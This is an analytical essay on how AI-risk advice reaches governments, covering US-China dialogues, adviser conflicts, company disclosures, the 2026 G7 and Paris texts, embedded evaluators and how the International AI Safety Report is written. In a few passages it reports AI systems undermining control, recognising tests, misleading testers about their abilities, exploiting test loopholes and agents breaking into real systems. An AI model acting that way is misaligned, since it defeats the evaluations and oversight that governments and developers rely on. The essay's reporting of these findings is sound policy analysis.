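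Unlike scientific assessments, these statements mix findings with recommendations, but they can still bring a technical finding to decision-makers quickly. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists told senior Chinese officials that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. The word "some" is important to this alignment finding, but the organisers' summary of the statement omits it and refers to "AI systems today".

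The London statement changed in translation as well. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original with an official Chinese version. Some damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks is "now likely" in the English but now hard to avoid in the Chinese. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

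These are probably mistakes, because it's hard to see who would gain from a lower cost figure and a higher death toll. But even after three days of work on a common text, British and Chinese officials reading the statement in their own languages would come away with different estimates.

The official record gives little support for the claim in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) that the first two statements advanced cooperation between the two countries. The organisers date the first dialogue to 31 October 2023, a day before the Bletchley summit opened. The scientists and the governments both called for international cooperation on AI risks, but diplomats had been working on the summit declaration for some time, so the scientists' wording can hardly have changed it so late.

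The timing of the London statement is more suggestive but proves little. Its signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate against AI-enabled attacks, and a month later the two presidents agreed to start official talks on AI. By then, however, both governments had their own reasons to worry about AI and hacking.

### Fourteen rounds between Washington and Beijing

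The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run a different kind of dialogue, mainly about military uses of AI. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), several participants recalled that Brookings approached Fu Ying, who chaired the Tsinghua centre, at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and that the first round followed in October. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to the centre's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

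According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the series, and the American and Chinese teams meet in neutral countries. The teams met online during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, was leading the American team by 2025.

Early on, the two teams discovered that they had no shared definitions for basic AI terms. They wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, recalled that everyone agreed on managing the risks of AI but kept having to ask what those risks were.

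The participants' proudest claim is about nuclear weapons. Their discussions identified human control over nuclear launch decisions as a point of agreement before Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in Lima in November 2024. Kahl mentioned both facts without saying that one caused the other. Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, went further and said the progress came from the glossary.

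The two presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", though Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement. Official statements do not confirm that the dialogue contributed to the declaration. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so at least the American position had another source. The dialogue may have helped to persuade Beijing, but the evidence for that comes from people who ran it or paid for it.

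At the same event, Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said more modestly that the experts had come to understand and trust one another, but that tension between their countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited.

A less well-known example may be better. *China, US launch AI dialogue* collects proposals that Chinese scholars made in May 2026 for the coming official talks. One of them, from the Tsinghua centre, suggested a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, and in September the governments agreed to create one. The idea, the date and the institution are all consistent with the proposal having influenced the agreement, but many other people were proposing the same thing, and a series of real incidents over the summer had given both governments a more pressing reason to act.

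The unofficial teams in the series also kept meeting during a long gap in official talks. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Ryan Hass, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, told Brookings that the May 2024 talks were "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations.

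### Is it always the same people?

The signatory lists give some support to the worry that a small circle of like-minded experts does all this work. Of the 32 people who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one of the three earlier statements. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers.

Some of the same people also appear on other routes, as Bengio does on the International AI Safety Report. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Yao have all signed IDAIS statements, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names them among the leaders of China's AI safety institute. Pan Xudong of Fudan University signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai and is also listed as a participant in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which covers research priorities.

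A few institutes also train many of the people who later fill advisory posts. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes a growing number of requests for expert input from AI companies writing safety policies and government bodies writing public policy. A record 74 people took GovAI's three-month fellowship that year. Leung helped found GovAI before she joined OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy has funded both GovAI and the Safe AI Forum.

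Overlap among the people involved can make one opinion look like several. A minister might hear the same warning from a safety institute, a scientific report and an unofficial dialogue, and take it as confirmed three times, when the people behind all three have been talking to one another for years. Meetings about extreme risks are also more likely to attract scientists who take those risks seriously than those who think the fears are overblown, so a consensus among attendees is a poor guide to opinion in the field.

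The circle is less uniform than it looks from a list of names. Its Chinese and American members live under rival governments and don't obviously gain at home by agreeing with each other. Their joint conclusion in London that current safeguards are far from adequate should therefore count for more than the same statement from one country's scientists. Some overlap is also unavoidable, because a country with only a handful of senior AI researchers will keep sending the same ones.

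### Advisers with a former employer

People move between AI companies and government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year, on condition that he did not lobby the British government for two years after leaving office. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, went on to run the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

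An adviser who owns shares in an AI developer, or hopes for a job there, has a financial reason to play down its problems. Rules that require advisers to sell their shares and wait before taking such a job deal with this fairly well, if someone enforces them. Habits of thought are harder to regulate. A person who has spent five years at a company that tests its own models may recommend that companies test their own models because that is the system they have seen working. A declaration of interests would not reveal this, and the adviser may not notice it either.

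A 2026 project at the Geneva Graduate Institute suggests that many people in the field share the concern. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, examines how informal diplomacy could reduce the gravest dangers from AI. They interviewed experts and surveyed 17 people, including diplomats, technical specialists, policymakers, academics and company staff. Respondents scored different groups out of five on qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information. Academic researchers had the highest average, 3.67, and companies the lowest, 2.54.

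The survey had only 17 respondents, so replacing two or three of them could have changed those averages noticeably. Ebner and colleagues acknowledge that companies were underrepresented, that they had trouble recruiting women and African experts, and that many respondents skipped the open questions. They don't claim to show that informal diplomacy causes better agreements. The survey is best read as a record of the opinions of some well-placed people, most of whom were advisers themselves.

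Despite this distrust, the project recommends involving companies more, by inviting the teams that build the models instead of policy or diplomatic staff. The usual defence of hiring from industry is similar, that the expertise exists nowhere else. Edelman made a related point in Geneva, noting that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came mainly from the private sector, with a lot of help from academia. A government that refused to hire anyone who had worked at a frontier developer would have few people who had trained a frontier model. Former employees also know which questions a company would prefer not to answer.

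The case for using advisers who have worked for AI companies is strongest when the work requires knowing how developers train and protect their models. It is weaker for much of advisers' other work. Judging whether a biology test was realistic takes a biologist, and spotting a sample that is too small takes a statistician, but neither needs to have worked for an AI company. Universities and government laboratories employ plenty of both. A shortage of experts also does not excuse a government from publishing its advisers' financial interests and past employers, which would let other delegations make up their own minds.

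Gjesvik warns that a small country like Norway easily loses talented staff to well-paid private jobs, and thinks such a country will probably have to specialise in a few niches to have any influence.

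## What do AI companies tell governments, and who can check it?

A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to start with the company that built it. Even a safety institute tests only what a developer has agreed to share. Companies pass on what they know through private briefings, published documents and voluntary promises. In June 2026, some of their chief executives also joined the G7 leaders for lunch. How much an outsider can check depends a good deal on which of these channels a company uses.

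### Briefings, system cards and promises

In a private briefing, a company can warn a minister about a model weeks before its release, and its engineers can answer questions immediately. But these briefings leave little public record. Burnham's office, for example, disclosed that he had spoken with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not what they told him, so nobody else can compare what they said with their companies' test results.

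Published documents are easier to examine. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card), which describes the tests its staff ran and the results. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers also promised to each publish a safety framework, the company's own policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. A diplomat in any country can read both documents, but the company chooses the tests and describes them itself.

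*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion held in July under rules of anonymity. Participants complained that beyond these documents they could see little of how frontier developers reduce risks internally. They suggested deciding which information should be public and which should go only to institutions and evaluators.

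The G7 has tried to make company reports comparable. Under its Hiroshima Process, developers can answer a common set of questions about how they follow the G7's code of conduct, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025 and 31 in the second, which appeared in October 2026, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The companies write the answers themselves, so the common format does not make them more reliable.

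Companies also speak to governments jointly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes papers on testing and safeguards, and its members have agreed to tell one another about certain threats and vulnerabilities. An official with little time can read one industry paper more easily than six company policies. But the Forum is likely to present a practice all its members already follow as best practice.

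### Why companies know more than anyone else

Developers have every kind of access that outside testers must request. They can also see how a model behaves when their staff use it and what millions of customers try to do with it.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the imbalance in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 article in *Science*. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. Industry's share of published research grew less, with papers that had at least one author from industry rising from 22% of those at leading AI conferences in 2000 to 38% in 2020. So universities still publish a lot of AI research, but few of their researchers can study the largest models from the inside.

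Companies also decide which results to publish. A developer that runs 40 tests for dangerous abilities and publishes 30 has not lied, but readers can't know whether the other ten were uninteresting, secret or embarrassing. Scientific panels have the same problem, including the United Nations panel, which has company employees among its members and relies partly on developers' data.

Lobbying disclosures to Congress show only a little of how AI companies make their case to governments. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000. These sums are modest for such companies. They exclude lobbying of other governments and would barely reflect contact such as a chief executive's lunch with seven heads of government.

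Governments have some power to demand evidence. The European Union's AI law requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and inform regulators. In the United States, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but participation is voluntary and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing. It gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, while the standards institute that houses the American testing centre has only a consultative role. The centre already had its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It isn't clear how these agreements will work alongside the order.

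### Lunch at Évian

As G7 president in 2026, France invited about a dozen technology executives to a working lunch on 17 June, the last day of the summit at Évian-les-Bains. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, found one precedent, a session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also under a French president. Kirton added that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that all had "minimal knowledge" of recent developments.

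The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The other G7 countries also had companies there, including France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI (The Next Web, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Emmanuel Macron, the host, sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff of Salesforce (Axios, *New global order*, 2026). The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence" (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). The guest lists that reporters published don't include any independent scientists or anyone from a safety institute.

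Five days earlier, the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had switched both off worldwide. Leaders whose own agencies and companies had just lost access might have wanted to know how serious the jailbreak was and who had confirmed it. But Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said the group did not address the suspension "head-on" and talked about the interdependence of supply chains instead. His account appears in POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), which also draws on accounts from other people in the room and one participant's detailed notes.

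The executives mainly presented proposals. Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, on trade in chips that excluded China, and on the use of AI in hacking, bioterrorism and intelligence. Altman proposed an international forum that would set testing standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". No published account mentions an executive presenting a test result. Some may have done so, since the lunch was private and lasted more than two hours, but the people who described it afterwards remembered discussion of standards and China.

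Much of what the public knows about the lunch comes from OpenAI. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum for safety standards and that the United States would lead it. He was the main named source on what governments thought of the proposal, which his company was promoting. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) notes that the other companies did not immediately answer questions about the discussion. Anthropic declined to comment to CNBC, whose reporting The Next Web relied on.

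The French president confirmed part of this at the closing press conference, where he announced a platform for several democracies to "jointly establish common standards" (Macron, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). He did not say that the United States would lead it. According to anonymous sources, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could. Lehane therefore had some support for his version, but he made the matter sound more settled than Macron did.

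### What the leaders put in writing

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements at Évian. Two have passages on AI, but none is mainly about it.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) cites the rapid advance of frontier models and asks finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and potential risks "in coordination with" financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. The list leaves out independent researchers and safety institutes. The statement also asks a group of cyber experts to share more information "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". That phrase presumably refers to Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed governments since April, but the statement gives no information about Mythos.

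Three weeks earlier, the G7 (2026) digital ministers had been more specific, recognising that malicious actors might misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks and develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also praised the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the leaders did not mention.

The other passage, in the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), says that research would benefit from "impartial evaluations" of AI models and common methods of assessment, to measure the effect on minors' safety. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes the words about evaluations and common standards but not the ones about minors. Anyone who read only that article would think that the G7 had endorsed impartial testing of AI in general. Within a month, an analyst with no evident reason to mislead had distorted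 the passage by leaving words out.

The executives' lunch probably had little effect on either text. Negotiators had been working on the statements for months, and the lunch took place hours before the summit closed. Companies could have influenced the drafts earlier through their governments, but the drafts are not public. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries access to advanced American models, but the scheme appears in neither passage.

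The follow-up is a better place to look for the executives' influence. Macron had promised a ministerial meeting in September. That month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The ministers met online on 20 October and produced a statement by the French chair, which binds the other members even less than a joint declaration would. The statement mentions a possible high-level group to coordinate the G7's existing work but records no decision to create one. It recommends drawing on existing bodies, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts.

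The chair's statement goes further than the June texts on one technical point. According to 春夏冬, its list of frontier-model risks includes unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The May declaration had mentioned only misuse, "design flaws" and vulnerabilities. In the meantime, several AI agents had broken into real computer systems and the companies had disclosed it, so it would be wrong to credit the lunch with this change.

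### Companies as signatories

Companies moved from advising on a text to signing one on 9 November 2026, when a meeting hosted by Macron in Paris, held mostly by video, ended in a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Six governments initially signed it (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

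The signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This could be very useful to a government with no testers of its own. But the declaration doesn't define "sensitive", and the person best placed to decide whether a result is sensitive usually works for the developer.

Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They hedged more on outside testing, promising to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside testing could probably sign that without changing anything. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak to be effective.

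The signatories named "model misalignment, including loss of control" among the risks they wanted to address, so an alignment concern reached a text that heads of government signed. It is less clear who put it there, because the companies, the governments and the civil society groups that supported the declaration, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, all had reasons to want it.

Two official copies of the declaration also differ. In Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds "verification" to that list. The Dutch copy also lists three more governments (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and omits one company, Sakana AI.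 A new signatory may have asked for the extra word, or one government may have posted an older draft. Verification is the part of the list that would let an outsider check a company's claims, and the two copies leave it unclear whether the signatories agreed on it.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Critics accuse large AI developers of regulatory capture, either by talking about catastrophe to obtain rules that keep out smaller rivals or by playing down the dangers of their products so that governments will leave them alone.

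David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the first charge in November 2026, when he called a plan by Amodei "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The plan, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, evaluators inside their offices, and government power to block risky training. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks had accused Anthropic of much the same thing a year earlier.

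Economists use "regulatory capture" to mean that an industry has steered its regulator into serving it. In this case it would work through cost, because a large developer can gain from a rule it has to pay for if the rule burdens smaller competitors more. If a compulsory audit cost $10 million for each model, a company with sales of $20 billion would barely notice, while a start-up that had raised $30 million would lose a third of its money.

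Some of what happened at Évian fits this charge. Lehane presented common standards as a way to provide "continued access to the frontier models", which OpenAI sells. Mensch warned that American companies would be "unassailable" in other countries if they owned and enforced the standards. Mistral competes with those companies, so he isn't neutral either. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the executives' proposal "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it, provided that civil society and governments take part and somebody enforces the standards. It argues that if the standards covered only technical questions, companies would solve their own problem of differing national rules while governments merely appeared to act. Brookings discloses below the article that Google and Meta are among its donors.

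The charge fits Amodei's plan less well. The plan applies to frontier developers, not to every start-up. Its waiting period would slow whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up, and Anthropic was among the leaders when Amodei proposed it. But a government that could block risky training might also make it harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier.

There is also some evidence for the opposite charge. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (TIME, 2023) draws on documents he obtained from the European Commission. They show that in 2022 OpenAI argued against strict duties for general-purpose models and told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself "a high-risk system". By the time the documents came out, Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. Political spending is further evidence. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg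 Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a fund with more than $100 million to support politicians who favour light regulation. This spending shows that some people in the industry want fewer rules, but it does not show that anyone has misreported a test.

Both charges can be true. One company may exaggerate risk while another plays it down, or the same company may stress the dangers of future models while saying little about the faults of the one it sells today. Neither charge shows whether the danger is real, since Amodei could stand to profit from a rule and still be right that it is necessary.

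Comparing what a company tells different audiences, as in the European documents, would help to tell exaggeration from understatement, but such documents usually come out years later, if at all. A list of planned tests, registered before anyone ran them, would also help by showing which results a company had held back, but no frontier developer is known to publish one.

The most useful way to check a company's claims is to compare them with those of an outsider who has studied the same model. If companies exaggerate or play down danger, their estimates should be consistently higher or lower than the outsider's. Mythos allows one such comparison. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and Kirton writes that it shocked every G7 leader. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).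 It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's warning therefore had a real basis, but leaders who heard only the alarming version got an exaggerated picture. One case can't show a pattern, and Epoch AI could review only what others had chosen to publish.

### The staff write to Washington

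Employees can tell governments things that their companies' policy teams would leave out. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

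The letter is some evidence against the theory that executives invented the danger to shut out rivals. If they had, more than a thousand of their own staff, many of them able to see the models at work, would have to be either deceived or helping to deceive others. But the signatories were self-selected from a much larger workforce, and many probably own shares in their employers and would gain from rules that protected those companies from competition.

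An open letter conveys little technical knowledge. It shows a government that many insiders are worried, but it contains no test results that an official could check, and most staff have probably agreed to keep their employers' secrets. Governments that signed the Paris declaration promised secure and confidential channels for employees to report serious risks on reasonable grounds, without legal or professional retaliation. Through such a channel, a researcher could give an official the evidence behind the worry. The United States did not sign the declaration, so the promise does not cover it.

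### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest check is to let outsiders work inside a company and publish what they find. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI, has gone furthest with this.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing whether AI agents that companies use internally might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and could ask for redactions. METR told readers that, except where the report said otherwise, nothing it had redacted was important to its conclusions. Diplomats can't see the missing text, but they at least have an outsider's word that it wouldn't change the conclusions.

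METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger from models that automate research. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers have no similar way to see what changed in any of the G7 texts. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report as well, and promised a further review if the revisions affected METR's opinions.

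Anthropic then made the arrangement more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's publications now include an independent assessment of how far AI is speeding up research and development at Anthropic.

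Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the state and have a legal right to see the books, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. METR's position is better for outsiders in one way, because METR publishes, while American bank examiners keep their reports confidential.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for studying models; and Goodfire, a company that examines models' inner workings (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each has agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

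The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers won't see questions the assessor wasn't allowed to ask. Delay is a particular problem for diplomacy, because a finding that appears a week after a summit can't affect its outcome. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse.

Using four assessors makes it less likely that one friendly group will shape the overall assessment, but it also brings in new interests. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now has access to OpenAI. METR works inside both companies, so it can compare them using the same methods, but any blind spot in those methods will affect what governments learn about both.

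## How is the International AI Safety Report written, and who controls its wording?

The governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. About 30 countries have since nominated someone to comment on its drafts, but no government approves the text. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on every sentence.

### Five publications in 21 months

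The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the work, according to its *International AI Safety Report* (2024). In February 2024 it published a short set of principles and procedures, which it said drew on best practice at similar bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. Seventy-five experts contributed, and the work took about six months. In a closing note, Bengio admitted that the short schedule meant the report omitted many important issues or covered them only briefly. He had also excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. For the next version, he invited evidence from companies and civil society groups, since companies were driving most of the progress in AI and also researching its risks.

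The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. It had 96 contributors, and its outside reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Part of it was out of date before it appeared, because OpenAI shared early test results for a model called o3 after the team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. o3 did far better than earlier models on hard programming and science problems, and it did well on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had thought was beyond AI for the time being. He added a note at the front to tell readers that AI had gained abilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

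A yearly report was too slow, so the team began publishing short updates between editions. The first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in October and covered new abilities and their implications for risk. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second update (2025) came out in November and covered safeguards and risk management. The updates seem to have had less outside review than the full editions. The October update lists five people who commented, and the November update lists three.

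The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of the Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed it. OpenAI was new to the list of reviewers and Zhipu AI was no longer on it, so the list included no leading Chinese developer. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

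### From a draft sentence to the final wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". The chair also appoints senior advisers. In 2026 these included Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who had started the IDAIS dialogues with Bengio.

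For the second edition, two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worked with three chapter leads and 28 other writers. Specialists in each subject commented on early drafts. The writers then combined the chapters into one draft, which went to the panel of government nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio and colleagues say they considered all this feedback and used it "where appropriate".

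The secretariat manages the process. In 2026 it had nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat helps recruit the writers, collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises the chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. It has no formal power to decide anything, but its staff handle every comment from a government nominee.

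Suppose one nominee thinks a draft's claim that current safeguards fail against determined attackers is too strong. The nominee sends a comment to the secretariat. Bengio and the secretariat then look for wording that the whole panel can accept, and if they fail, Bengio decides. The nominee sees a near-final version and can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used that right in the interim version. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later versions to say more about AI's effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

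Neither full edition lists an appendix of differing views in its contents. Bengio may have settled every dispute, or nominees with doubts may have chosen not to record them. The team does not appear to publish the drafts or the panel's comments, so outsiders can't tell which.

It is also unclear which rules applied to the second edition. The 2024 procedures covered only the interim version and the first full edition, and called for a review before any further report. The UK government's page about the procedures records a new list of panel members in July 2025 but no new rules. The second edition's brief description of how its reviewers took part doesn't mention a right to dissent.

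### "Technical feedback only"

The October 2025 update and the second edition state that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The two earlier versions include no such phrase in their descriptions of the panel. For the interim version, Bengio thanked the panel for helping to shape the report's scope and for commenting on the draft.

Technical feedback might be that a study is weak, a number is out of date, or a sentence is stronger than the evidence supports. Limiting feedback to technical points lets a government send a nominee without accepting the report's conclusions, and lets the writers reject inconvenience as a reason to remove a finding.

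But a nominee can easily present a political objection as a technical one. A nominee who wants "likely" changed to "possible" may have read the studies more carefully than the writers, or may come from a government that would prefer a milder sentence. Seoighe's complaint about tone was arguably partly technical and partly political, since he was concerned with how policymakers would react.

The nominees have varied jobs, and not all of them are trained to judge a technical study. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice includes professors, Canada's chief science adviser, the chief technology officer of Sony, whom Japan nominated, and a deputy general counsel at the US Commerce Department. According to the notice, panel members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries.

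### Which governments stood behind each edition?

The EU, the UN and 30 countries, including China and the United States, had nominees on the panel for the interim version. The OECD joined them for the first full edition. The second edition lists the same three organisations and 29 of the countries, all but the United States.

The Trump administration seems to have taken part at first. When Trump took office in January 2025, the American nominee was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. By July the government had a new nominee, Abby Warren, from the same department. Bengio and colleagues still counted 30 countries in October, so the United States probably dropped out in the last few months before publication. Bengio said it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a reporter's question about why, so nobody outside knows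 whether it objected to the content or was withdrawing from international projects, as it was doing elsewhere.

Publicity for the report makes the change hard to notice. According to the official announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), a panel with nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations" backed the second edition. That is true, because 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but a hurried reader will remember more than 30 countries. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the exact number of countries, 29, on Bengio's website. The UK government went further in its press release about the interim version, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, and said that over 30 nations supported the research.

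In practice, a government backs the report by nominating an expert and allowing its own name to appear. It may also help publicise the report. For example, the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page names the country's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and the Australian groups that reviewed the draft.

No government has agreed to the findings. Bengio, the chair, is responsible for the text, but a disclaimer in the first edition says that the report doesn't represent his views, those of any individual writer or adviser, or those of the governments that supported it. The second edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent".

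The American withdrawal therefore changed less than it might seem to. Many of the second (2026) edition's writers work in the United States, and the largest American developers reviewed it. An American diplomat can now say that Washington never supported that edition, but a French or Chinese diplomat who disliked a finding could also say that their government never approved it. Governments would find this harder if they had agreed to each sentence, as they do with summaries of climate science.

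Ministers write the forewords, so a delegate who quotes from one is quoting a politician's view, not a finding of the Safety Report. The second edition makes no policy recommendations, but in his foreword India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data "essential". British and French ministers used theirs in the first edition to call for "bold and ambitious action".

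### A finding that changed

Between the two editions, the team became more worried that AI models can recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is, which undermines the evaluations that governments rely on.

In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that in a small number of studies, models had recognized that they were being tested and then misled the testers about their own abilities or training objectives. Most of this evidence came from laboratory experiments, and the team was very unsure what it meant for models in ordinary use.

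In February, Bengio and colleagues listed the problem among the most important developments since the first edition. They said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Newer models reasoned at greater length before answering, and researchers had more examples to study. But neither the list nor the executive summary repeats October's warning about laboratory evidence. The new evidence may have justified the firmer wording, but a diplomat who reads only the summary can't judge whether it did.

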